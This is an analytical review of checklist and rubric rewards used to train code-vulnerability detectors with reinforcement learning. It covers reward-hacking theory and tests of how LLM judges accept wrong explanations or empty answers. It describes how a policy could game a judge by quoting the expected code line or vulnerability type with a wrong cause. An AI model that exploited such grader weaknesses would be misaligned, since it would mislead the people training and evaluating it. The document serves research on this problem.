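The rest of the reference item doesn't help much either. The description in NIST's *CVE-2024-46769 Detail* (2024) repeats the commit message almost word for word, including the missing null pointer check but not what happens as a result. Full marks for reasoning require a consequence as well as a cause, so unless the checklist writer supplied a consequence, the judge has to accept any plausible one. Li and colleagues give one, a possible crash while the device starts up.

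Missing checks are a broad class of flaw. In *VULPO*'s tests, every model did badly on improper access control (CWE-284). Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such flaws often consist of missing logic rather than an unsafe operation. The template can't be the cause, since most of those models never trained with this reward. But fixes for such flaws presumably tend to add code, so the evidence mark is least dependable on a kind of flaw that models already handle badly.

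### Correct answers that lose marks

A strict judge can fail a correct answer at the gate over the name of the flaw, as with the race condition in the keyboard driver. A response about the Intel driver might quote the right call and explain the missing check, but call the flaw an unchecked return value (CWE-252) instead of the official category, null pointer dereference (CWE-476). A strict judge would give it −0.4. A response that named a null pointer dereference and quoted the same call, but gave a nonsensical cause, would get 0.6.

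The later version of *VULPO* gives a rough idea of how often a response names the right type of vulnerability but the wrong cause, or the reverse. Li and colleagues examined 5,527 responses in which DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than their policy, had correctly called code vulnerable. Of the 1,907 with the right CWE category, 14.3% gave a wrong or unrelated cause. Of the 3,620 with the wrong category, 7.5% gave the right cause. Each kind of mismatch therefore accounts for about 270 responses. The checklist matches types more loosely than this comparison did, so it would probably accept some of the responses with the right cause but the wrong category. It would also accept more responses with a wrong cause.

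A response can also lose points, though fewer, for reaching the same flaw by a different route. For the greeting function, a response might cite the declaration `char buf[24]`, say that `strcpy` copies without a limit, and recommend a copying function that takes one. The explanation is correct and the repair is good, but the checklist names the `strcpy` line and a missing length check. If the judge gave half marks for both evidence and reasoning, the response would get 0.7, only 0.1 more than the one that blamed a null pointer.

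### In defence of the weights

Better reasoning always raises the reward when the verdict is correct and the evidence stays the same, so a policy that can explain a flaw gains nothing by explaining it badly. The gate prevents quotations from adding to the reward when the verdict is wrong. On vulnerable code, the rules accept snippets with the same meaning, so responses can paraphrase the code or tidy its formatting without being penalized.

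The low weight on evidence has a less obvious benefit. These are the possible rewards once a response has passed the gate:

| Reasoning | Lowest reward (no evidence) | Highest reward (exact snippet) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Partly correct | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A quotation can raise the score of a worse explanation to that of a better one, but no higher. Li and colleagues don't mention this property, but 0.2 is the largest weight on evidence that preserves it while reasoning counts for 0.4. If evidence counted for 0.3 and the other weights stayed the same, the "unsafe copy" response would get 0.9 and beat a full explanation without a citation.

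### When a reward is hackable

A proxy is a reward that stands in for what the designers really want, and the checklist is one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy is open to abuse. Write *J*₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

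*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In words, the proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one. Ties don't count.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Omissions are harmless as long as their total value is no more than the value of any single thing the proxy still counts.

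If the true reward for a response is just its reasoning grade, the checklist is unhackable among policies that pass the gate and give the same kind of response every time, because the ranges in the table above don't overlap. This fits a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

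Language models, however, don't give the same kind of response every time. Skalse and colleagues proved that once the set includes all policies that choose at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is the sum of each response's reward times its probability, so shifting probability between responses trades one improvement for another. If the two rewards give those improvements different relative weights, some shift raises one average and lowers the other. The checklist sets a relative weight when it gives a quotation half as many points as an explanation.

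For example, one policy never cites code and explains the flaw correctly 40% of the time, giving a wrong cause otherwise. Its average score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. Another policy scores higher, at 0.6, by always quoting the exact line, even though it always gives a wrong cause.

The gap grows when the better policy sometimes fails the gate. If it gives a complete answer with probability *q* and otherwise scores −0.4, its average score is 1.4*q* − 0.4, which exceeds 0.6 only when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. For it to outscore a policy that always quotes the line and adds a vague reason, *q* must be above 6/7, or about 86%.

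A policy seems unlikely to always find the right type and line without understanding the flaw, at least for flaws like the one in the keyboard driver. Doing so seems more plausible for buffer overflows around `strcpy`. All the models in *VULPO*'s tests did relatively well on that category, which Li and colleagues attribute to its recognisable code patterns.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The definition counts a reward as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies wrongly, even if training would never come across them. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the same impossibility result holds for them.

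### Errors among the highest scores

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more forgiving definition. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises the definition by calling the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

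If the true reward is again the reasoning grade, the checklist reward passes this test as long as the judge is careful and the checklists are sound. A response must then explain the flaw correctly to earn the maximum of 1.0, so a policy that reached the maximum would explain every flaw correctly. But if surface matching lets the null-pointer story earn 1.0 too, a policy can reach the maximum without explaining any flaw correctly.

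Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why mistakes at the top do the most damage. They analyse training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty has a known form:

final probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Because the reward sits in an exponent, high scores count for far more than low ones. Suppose the starting policy gives a complete answer 5% of the time, the right type and line with a wrong cause 15% of the time, and fails the gate otherwise. With β = 0.2, the formula gives:

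| | Complete answer | Wrong cause, exact line | Fails the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| After training, careful judge | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| After training, judge adds 0.4 to wrong causes | 25% | 75% | under 1% |
| After training, judge adds 0.4 to failures | 66% | 27% | 7% |

An error of 0.4 lowers the share of complete answers by 4 points when it applies to the failures, which make up most of the starting responses, but by 45 points when it applies to the wrong causes.

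Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the true quality of responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy only changes their order. They also calculate the results for several kinds of error. When the proxy reverses the order of the best responses, results look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point but collapse as it moves further away. When the proxy ranks only the top 10% or so correctly, results still come close to the best possible.

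These assumptions don't quite fit the code-security training. The checklist reward takes only eight values, so ties are common. Both security papers also set β to zero, which removes the penalty. The formula gives no final policy when β is zero, but it puts more weight on the top-scoring responses as β approaches zero. Real training stops long before that limit, so the percentages in the table illustrate only the direction of the effect.

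Rubrics seem to be weakest where, according to the theory, accuracy matters most. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompt alone, then compared the rubric scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences between pairs of responses. The rubrics scored the preferred response higher in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than chance. Ties are likely when two good responses satisfy the same criteria. A checklist based on a known flaw draws on more information than a rubric based on a prompt, but it can also produce ties. The checklist for the greeting function's overflow gives 1.0 both to a correct explanation and to one that adds the false claim about `printf`.

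## Training comparisons between coarse rewards and checklists

Rewarding a model for quotations doesn't necessarily train it to rely on them. Several groups have tested this kind of reward by varying it and measuring the resulting models. Models trained with rewards that ignored the explanation were worse at detecting flaws than models trained with rewards that checked it. The checklist also did better than a plain root-cause match, but by a smaller margin, and in many of these tests the same judge was used for both training and grading.

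### Four rewards for one small model

In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of their four rewards. Before reinforcement learning, they gave the model supervised training on analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight analyses of each piece of code, and the judge threw out those with the wrong root cause. The test examples came from later commits than the training examples.

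| Reward | What happened during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| CWE match | Performance fell sharply, and the policy called nearly everything safe |
| Binary label | The policy ended below its supervised starting point |
| Root-cause match | Performance improved steadily |
| Checklist | Performance improved steadily, and more efficiently |

Li and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

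They blame the binary reward's failure on lucky guesses. In their sample from the untrained model, about nine in ten responses that correctly called code vulnerable gave the wrong cause.

The November version of *VULPO* reports a similar experiment in which the binary label made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. The share of correct responses was 57.56%, against 58.44% for a model with supervised training alone. This measure counts single responses, so a model that called everything safe would get 50%. The drop from supervised training alone is less than one percentage point, which looks more like a failure to learn than serious damage.

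Li and colleagues say the policy collapses under the CWE-match reward because naming the right category is much harder than calling code safe. Suppose a policy reports a flaw in every function and names an accepted category a tenth of the time. It averages −0.8 on vulnerable code. If the reward also penalises every reported flaw in fixed code, the policy averages −1 there and −0.9 overall. Calling everything safe scores higher, averaging 0. The paper doesn't specify how this reward treats an unrelated category on fixed code. If it counted one as correct, as the paper's CWE-based test does, both strategies would average 0, and the collapse would be harder to explain.

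The four rewards differ in which reports they penalise, as well as in how closely explanations are graded. The binary reward penalises any flaw the policy reports in fixed code, while the root-cause match, the checklist and the test all accept reports of unrelated flaws. A policy trained on the binary label therefore learns to hold back reports that the test would accept. Some of its deficit may come from this mismatch rather than from coarse grading.

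The test also closely resembles one of the rewards. Li and colleagues grade the trained models on the root-cause match, using the same judge and prompts as the root-cause reward, so it isn't surprising that a policy trained on that measure beats policies trained on labels or categories. The checklist policy's result is more informative, since it trained on a different prompt and still did better on the root-cause test.

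### How much the checklist adds

The main measure in *From SFT to RL* is P-Pass@1, the percentage of response pairs that are correct. For each flaw, the policy writes eight responses to the vulnerable code and eight to the fixed code, which make eight pairs. A pair is correct only if the policy identifies the known flaw and its root cause in the vulnerable code and doesn't report that flaw in the fixed code. P-Pass@1 was 7.45% for the untrained Qwen3-4B, 14.95% after supervised training and 21.08% for the final model.

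Li and colleagues correctly describe this as a 183% improvement over the untrained model, but that figure combines the effects of supervised training, reinforcement learning and the choice of reward. They attribute the final model to the checklist reward, although the paper's default reward is the root-cause match. Isolating the checklist's effect requires comparing the 21.08 with a GRPO run that used the root-cause match.

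The closest candidates are three runs on the full training set, which differed only in the order of the examples and scored 18.77, 18.78 and 18.90. The paper doesn't specify which reward they used, but it was presumably the default.

The supervised score of 14.95 isn't quite the right baseline for reinforcement learning either, because GRPO seems to have started from a weaker model than the one in the results table. Longer supervised training raised the supervised score but left the policy with less variety to explore, and GRPO's final score was 9.1% lower when it started after five passes through the supervised data instead of three. Li and colleagues report a 15.7% gain for a run on a reduced training set that scored 16.02, which implies a starting score of about 13.8.

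| Stage | P-Pass@1 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | |
| Start of reinforcement learning (inferred) | about 13.8 | about 6.4 |
| GRPO, apparently with the root-cause match | 18.90 | about 5 |
| GRPO with the checklist | 21.08 | 2.2 |

On this reading, the checklist accounts for about a sixth of the total improvement. With the checklist, the share of flaws for which at least one of the eight pairs was correct also rose from at most 42.43% to 47.01%, and the F1 score, which balances missed flaws against false alarms, rose from at most 34.95 to 38.25.

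I think the checklist probably did help, but 2.2 points isn't a large margin for what seems to be one training run per setting. With 985 pairs of functions in the test set, the standard error from the choice of test examples is at most 1.3 points for each score. Nobody has measured how much the score would vary if the same training were repeated. Other choices had effects of similar size, such as removing the easiest and hardest training examples, which lowered P-Pass@1 by 2.75 points.

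The paper also breaks the pairs down by type of error. Adding up its categories gives the rates at which each model reports the known flaw:

| Model | P-Pass@1 | Finds the flaw in vulnerable code | Still reports it in fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| After supervised training | 14.95 | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| Final model, checklist reward | 21.08 | 26.0% | 10.0% |
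| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 21.55 | 25.0% | 9.1% |

The final model performs about as well as its much larger teacher, but it still misses the known flaw about three-quarters of the time. Compared with supervised training alone, it finds about 50% more flaws, but it also wrongly reports the old flaw in fixed code nearly twice as often. Some of the gain therefore comes from reporting flaws more often, though that alone would not explain the rise in P-Pass@1.

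The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the results in this table. The final model scored 20.89 when Li and colleagues regraded it with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a judge of similar size from another developer. They give no second score for the root-cause runs, so the 2.2-point advantage is based on one judge's scores.

### Removing parts of the checklist

In the revised *VULPO*, Li and colleagues trained three policies to test the dimensions of the checklist. One had the full reward, one had no reasoning marks, and one had neither reasoning nor evidence marks, so its reward depended only on naming the right type of flaw. Adding the evidence marks helped somewhat, and then adding the reasoning marks helped more. These results, too, appear only as curves.

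Removing the reasoning marks did the most harm, which is some evidence against surface matching on a large scale. If the judge had given full reasoning marks whenever a response quoted the expected code, those marks would have duplicated the evidence marks. Removing them would then have narrowed the gaps between responses without changing their order, and the policy should have learned much the same things. The reasoning marks must therefore have contained information that the quotations didn't.

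The ablation doesn't measure how often the judge accepts wrong explanations. If it accepted one in five, for example, its marks would still favour good explanations on average, and a policy would still learn more with them than without them. The policy's test score wouldn't reveal these errors either if the grader made the same ones. A second judge gave the final *VULPO* model 22.32 instead of 22.60, which rules out a large effect specific to one judge but not a weakness that both share.

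Li and colleagues tested evidence without reasoning, but they did not test the reverse. Even a careful judge gives the null-pointer explanation of the buffer overflow 0.2 for its quotation. Training a policy with only the verdict and reasoning marks would show whether that 0.2 is still worth awarding once the judge grades the reasoning.

In an apparent exception, an ablation in the November version of *VULPO* removed the separate marks for location and for matching the CVE description, and the share of correct responses fell only from 68.25% to 67.91%. The F1 score fell from 70.45 to 68.45. The judge was still checking the root cause, because a response had to give the right one to count as correct. In the revised version, the verdict requires only the right type of flaw, so removing the reasoning marks removes the only check on the cause.

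Together, the two ablations suggest that checking the cause matters much more than where the check appears in the formula. The additional marks for pointing at the right code seem to help a little, though in the November experiment the difference is small enough to be noise.

### Extra weight for hard examples

*VULPO* also multiplies rewards by two weights, one for vulnerable code and one for examples the policy rarely gets right. In the revised version of *VULPO*, this difficulty scaling raised the score from 19.91 to 22.60, a gain of 2.7 points. The checklist seems to add slightly less, 2.2 points over the root-cause match.

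The November ablation separates the two weights:

| Location and relevance marks | Weight for vulnerable code | Weight for hard examples | Correct responses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 59.41% | 55.93 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 60.68% | 56.10 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 65.69% | 66.16 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 67.91% | 68.45 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 68.25% | 70.45 |

Most of the improvement comes from the weight for vulnerable code. Without either weight, the policy scored 59.41%, only a point above supervised training alone, even though the judge checked the root cause.

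That is puzzling because in *From SFT to RL* a root-cause reward without such weights seems to have raised P-Pass@1 by about 5 points. The judge may partly explain the difference. In November, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for both training and testing. In their later check of candidate judges, it accepted many more wrong explanations than GPT-OSS-120B did. This is only a guess, because the measures also differ.

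Scores from the two versions also cannot be compared, because the judge changed. The untrained Qwen3-4B has an F1 score of 37.96 in the November paper and 15.20 in *From SFT to RL*, on test sets of the same size from the same kind of data. The later trained model's lower score, 38.25 against the November model's 70.45, therefore does not show that the detector became worse.

The weight for vulnerable code changes how readily the policy reports a flaw. On 31 flaws published from 2025 onwards, each with eight pairs of responses, the November model got 75 of 248 pairs right, up from 39 for the untrained model, so it had become better at telling the two versions of the code apart. But it had also become more likely to report a flaw, and in 71 pairs it reported the old flaw in both versions, up from 26.

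### Detectors trained without a checklist

Li and colleagues compare their model with four earlier approaches, including MARCO, R2Vul and VulnLLM-R. MARCO is their name for a method by Simoni and colleagues, which uses GRPO with a reward based mainly on the binary label. R2Vul, by Weyssow and colleagues, trains on pairs of sound and flawed explanations that a larger model wrote in advance. VulnLLM-R, by Nie and colleagues, uses supervised training on a larger model's reasoning. These are their results in *From SFT to RL*, with the rates again added up from the paper's categories:

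| Model | P-Pass@1 | Finds the flaw in vulnerable code | Still reports it in fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MARCO's method | 11.52 | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, R2Vul's method | 5.36 | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| VulnLLM-R, 7 billion parameters, as released | 5.08 | 6.8% | 5.3% |

Only the MARCO result gives much evidence about rewards. MARCO trains the same small model with GRPO and a coarse reward, and it scores below the 14.95 of supervised training alone, which is consistent with the four-way comparison. However, this result comes from a reproduction. Simoni and colleagues hadn't released their model, so Li and colleagues rebuilt the method as best they could.

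R2Vul and VulnLLM-R differ from the checklist model in training data and algorithm, so their low scores can't be attributed to the lack of a checklist. Li and colleagues blame R2Vul's low scores on explanations written by a model that had already seen the answer. A student model that imitates such explanations learns to mention CVE numbers and flaw types that aren't in the code. In their own experiment, supervised training on analyses written without the answer and then filtered by the judge gave about three times the P-Pass@1 of training on analyses written with the answer.

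The test also favours Li and colleagues' own method. According to *VULPO*, the papers behind MARCO and R2Vul assessed their models by the binary label, so neither method was aimed at the root-cause measure used in this test.

Some newer detectors do not use a judge. *Antares* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to search a code repository for a flaw, with a reward whose several components a program calculates from the record of the search. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group mainly at Singapore Management University, is a more useful comparison. Its system, VulAgentRL, rewards cited evidence without grading the explanation.

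VulAgentRL works on a code property graph, a map of the program in which every element, such as a variable or a function call, has a number. The policy queries the graph to find out, for example, which functions call the one under inspection, and then reports a verdict, a CWE category and the numbers of the elements that support its verdict. A program compares those numbers with the ones that Claude Opus 4.7 cited when it investigated the same function successfully. The reward is:

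reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × category

The evidence score is the F1 overlap between the policy's citations and Claude's. Suppose the policy cites four elements, Claude cited five, and three are the same. Precision is then 3/4, recall is 3/5 and the overlap is 0.67, which adds 0.13 to the reward. Citing a large part of the program lowers precision, so the policy can't get a high score by listing everything. The evidence score counts even when the verdict is wrong, but a response with a wrong verdict can earn at most 0.2.

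Li, Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time and counted how often the model classified both versions of a function correctly:

| Training | Both versions correct |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.4% |
| GRPO, verdict reward | 27.7% |
| GRPO, verdict and category | 28.9% |
| GRPO, verdict, category and evidence | 37.8% |

The verdict reward again achieved little, but here the policy drifted towards answering "vulnerable". It labelled both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward. In *From SFT to RL*, the CWE reward drove the policy towards "safe". On a balanced set of pairs, a binary verdict reward gives the same average reward for always answering "vulnerable" as for always answering "safe", so the direction of the drift probably depends on the policy's earlier tendencies and other training details.

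In VulAgentRL, the evidence reward made by far the largest difference, whereas in *VULPO* the evidence marks helped only somewhat. One reason may be that evidence is harder to find in VulAgentRL. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that 71.7% of a sample of 138 vulnerable functions needed information from outside the function for a correct verdict, so the policy often has to investigate before it can cite the right elements. A *VULPO* policy already has the relevant code in its prompt and only needs to copy a line. VulAgentRL also has no reasoning reward that could account for some of the improvement.

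These results don't show that rewarding citations leads to correct explanations, because the test checks only the verdicts. The null-pointer explanation would pass. However, a program compares each verdict with the dataset label, so the grader can't share a judge's weaknesses. The test set also seems small, since VulAgentRL's 10.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report a significance test for the 8.9-point gain from evidence.

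### Rubrics in medicine and science

Outside security, the closest parallel to the checklist is *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues. Their best variant beat rewards from a judge that gave one overall grade without a rubric or reference. The relative improvement was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

Much of this advantage may come from the reference answer rather than the checklist. Gunjal and colleagues also trained against a judge that gave a single grade but could see the reference answer. The rubric reward matched or surpassed this judge, a weaker result than its lead over the judge without a reference. The security experiments show a similar pattern, with fairly close scores for the root-cause match and the checklist, which both use the reference item. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics written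 with the reference answer trained better policies than rubrics written from the question alone.

HealthBench's grading resembles the training more closely than GPQA-Diamond's does. On HealthBench, a language model checks responses against criteria written by physicians. These criteria are independent of the training rubrics, but the method is the same, so a policy that had learned to score well with rubric judges could do well without giving better medical advice. GPQA-Diamond has one correct option per question, so a persuasive explanation doesn't help. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which may reflect the difference in grading, or simply that a longer, more complete answer helps more on medical questions than on a multiple-choice test.

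Viswanathan and colleagues drew their checklists from users' instructions, with items such as whether the response keeps to a requested length. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the responses, with help from small programs for items that code can check. Instead of GRPO, they used direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two stored responses.

Training with checklist rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks, including gains of 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. Conventional reward models helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. Judges not used in training graded most of these tests, and one benchmark, IFEval, checks instructions with programs, so the gains are less likely to come from something peculiar to the training judge. But whether a response follows an instruction depends mostly on visible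 features of the text, so these results provide little evidence about whether a judge can tell a correct explanation from a wrong one that contains the same words.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest increase in a rubric score. The training data came from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents in a collection of the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. GPT-OSS-120B turned passages into questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered without seeing the passage. A smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the passage and the rubric, so it could check answers against the source, unlike the checklist judge in *From SFT to RL*.

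On questions held back from training, the untrained model earned 26.1% of the available marks, a model with supervised training earned 41.8%, and the GRPO model earned 71.7%. The same judge graded all three. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't rule out reward hacking specific to that judge, and they hadn't compared its grades with those of people or other judges.

The rubrics may reward surface matching. Each criterion lists expected keywords, and the judge is prompted to use them in scoring, so a policy might gain marks for using a field's vocabulary even when its answer is wrong. The rubrics also include required elements and a scoring guide, so this may not happen often, but the experiment has no run without the keywords for comparison.

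Four benchmarks with known answers provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge:

| Benchmark | Untrained model | After GRPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53% | 85.44% | 0.91 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06% | 52.88% | 2.82 |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.22% | 33.93% | 8.71 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.24% | 32.32% | 8.08 |

The policy improved on all four tests, which would be surprising if it had learned only how to get higher scores from the judge. The gains are much smaller than the 45.6-point rise in the rubric score, but the tests don't measure the same things as the rubric, and much of that rise could be real improvement in writing complete technical answers.

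The two science results are less impressive than they look. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the untrained model did no better. Training may have taught it some science reasoning, or to work through a question and settle on an option more reliably. The Diamond questions are also a subset of the Main ones, so the two gains aren't independent.

Bhattarai and colleagues report one GRPO run and no run with a binary or single-grade reward. Their results support training against rubrics over leaving the model untrained, but they can't show whether grading by separate criteria worked better than asking the same judge, given the same passage, for a single grade.

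## Tests of whether judges check reasoning or match words

The most direct way to measure how often a judge accepts wrong explanations is to have people mark a fixed set of responses as right or wrong, then count the judge's mistakes. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale for code security. Other groups have altered responses or prompts in ways that shouldn't affect a judge's verdict, to see whether it changes. In these tests, some judges accepted responses that used the right vocabulary but didn't give a right explanation. The judge used for checklist training did much better, but only on responses from a model that hadn't yet been trained against it.

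### Four hundred responses checked by hand

Before choosing a judge, Li and colleagues sampled 400 responses that the untrained Qwen3-4B had written about vulnerable code. Three candidate judges graded them, and the researchers verified the verdicts by hand. *From SFT to RL* and the revised *VULPO* give the same results:

| Judge | Wrong verdicts out of 400 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59 | 14.75% |
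| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 1.25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.25% |

All 59 of GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes were false acceptances. In most of them, the response named the right type of flaw, or a similar one, but its reasoning was wrong. *VULPO* reports that GPT-4.1 mini often focused on vulnerability keywords and failed to verify the root cause rigorously. This is surface matching in real responses, and GPT-4.1 mini would probably have accepted the null-pointer explanation of the greeting function's overflow.

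The GPT-OSS models made few mistakes, and most were of a different kind, such as marking a response as having reported no flaw when it plainly had. Such an error denies a reward to a good answer rather than rewarding a bad one. Both GPT-OSS models ran at their highest reasoning setting, which GPT-4.1 mini doesn't have, and this may explain part of the gap.

### A judge that always answers "incorrect"

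GPT-4.1 mini gave the right verdict 341 times (85%). A judge could score higher by rejecting everything, because the untrained Qwen3-4B rarely finds the real flaw.

*From SFT to RL* gives two figures for estimating how many of the 400 responses described earlier were correct. In the breakdown of those responses, about 15 (3.75%) gave the right cause. On the full test set, the same model identified the known flaw in 8.6% of its responses to vulnerable code, which would be about 35 in 400.

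| | If 15 were correct | If 35 were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "incorrect" | 96% | 91% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 85% |
| Responses GPT-4.1 mini accepted | 15 + 59 = 74 | 35 + 59 = 94 |
| Share of those acceptances that were false | 80% | 63% |

So GPT-4.1 mini did worse than a judge that never reads the response. Most of its acceptances were probably false, so a root-cause reward that used it as the judge would have rewarded this model more often for wrong explanations than for right ones.

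These numbers are rough because the paper doesn't specify whether the breakdown used the same 400 responses as the check of the judges, or whether all of them concerned vulnerable code. If half concerned fixed code, the 15 correct responses would be 7.5% of the 200 about vulnerable code, close to the figure from the full test set.

The estimate also helps with a puzzle from the training comparisons. The untrained Qwen3-4B's F1 score was 37.96 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge but only 15.20 with GPT-OSS-120B. Suppose GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepts 14.75% of responses to vulnerable code, as in the check. The model's apparent detection rate then rises from 8.6% to 23.4%, and if false alarms on fixed code stay at 4.9%,

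F1 = 2 × 23.4 / (2 × 23.4 + 4.9 + 76.6) = 36.5%.

That is nearly the November score. The test sets may have differed, but the change of judge seems enough to explain most of the drop.

GPT-OSS-120B made one mistake, far fewer than the 15 to 35 that a judge would make by rejecting every response. Its error rate is less certain on the dangerous responses, which identify the right type of flaw, or a similar one, but give wrong reasoning. Most of GPT-4.1 mini's 59 mistakes were on such responses, so the sample contained at least 30 of them, and GPT-OSS-120B apparently rejected them all. With no errors in 30 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit for the error rate is about 10%. The true rate could well be close to zero, but the sample is too small to rule out, say, one false acceptance in twenty.

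GPT-OSS-20B looks weaker given the base rate. If its five mistakes were all false rejections, it rejected between a seventh and a third of the correct responses. Such mistakes would hinder the training of a policy that seldom finds the flaw, because they withhold reward from its few correct responses.

### What the hand check leaves open

All 400 responses came from a model that had never trained against any of these judges. Reinforcement learning makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including kinds of answers that are rare at the start. A kind of answer that the model gives once in a thousand responses before this training has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in a sample of 400. The next section covers another group's measurements of judges' errors on individual criteria during training.

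The check also seems to concern the root-cause judgment, since it records one right or wrong verdict per response and the papers discuss the errors in terms of root causes. The checklist judge has a different task, because it gives three grades and doesn't see the reference item. A checklist could make this judge more accurate by stating the expected mechanism in one line. It could also make the judge less accurate, because the judge must decide whether "unsafe copy" is a correct or only partly correct explanation, a difference of 0.2 in the reward.

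The prompts also differ in how they handle a right verdict with a wrong cause. The root-cause prompt has a separate grade for it, while the checklist prompt has the judge mark the verdict correct before grading the cause. A judge that was reliable with the root-cause prompt might be more lenient with the checklist prompt because it has already marked the response correct. Grading the same 400 responses with both prompts would be an easy way to test this.

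### Right labels with wrong reasons

A check tests a judge more severely when more responses give the right category but the wrong cause. The frequency of such responses varies greatly between models. Among responses with the right category, the cause was wrong in 9 of 16 (56%) from the untrained Qwen3-4B and 14.3% of 1,907 from DeepSeek-R1.

A judge that accepted every response with the right category would therefore appear to improve as the policy improved, even though it checked only the category. With only 16 responses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 33% to 77%, but even the low end is well above DeepSeek-R1's rate.

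The label alone is an even poorer guide to whether the model found the right cause. DeepSeek-R1 called the vulnerable code vulnerable in 5,527 of 6,560 responses (84%). It gave the right cause in only about 1,900 (29%), a total obtained by adding up figures in *VULPO*.

A language model, presumably GPT-OSS-120B, also judged which causes were right in these breakdowns. If it accepts some wrong explanations, the true shares of right labels with wrong reasons are higher than reported.

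### When two judges agree

When Li and colleagues regraded their trained models' responses with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they also measured how well it agreed with GPT-OSS-120B. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts a response. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.85 for the final model in *From SFT to RL* and 0.81 for the one in *VULPO*.

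Unlike the hand check, this comparison covers responses from trained models. The two judges come from different developers, so their high agreement makes it unlikely that the policy's score depends on a quirk of GPT-OSS-120B. The agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges make.

Suppose two judges grade 100 responses as follows:

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A accepts** | 28 | 3 |
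| **Judge A rejects** | 3 | 66 |

The two judges agree on 94 of 100 responses. Each accepts 31%, so chance agreement is 0.31² + 0.69² = 0.57, and kappa is 0.86. If 10 of the 28 responses they both accept quote the right line but explain it wrongly, more than a third of their joint acceptances are mistakes. Kappa is still 0.86, because the calculation doesn't use the correct verdicts.

Li and colleagues' two judges also use the same CVE description, commit message and diff. If that material is vague about the vulnerability's cause, both have to grade leniently or guess. Having people grade a modest sample of the trained model's responses, without seeing either judge's verdict, would be more informative than adding a third language model as a judge.

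### Empty answers accepted against a reference answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme failure of this kind in judges that had been given the correct answer. The judges saw a question, its reference answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference. The right verdict was always no, because the responses contained no answer. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were openers such as "Thought process:" or the word "Solution" in various languages.

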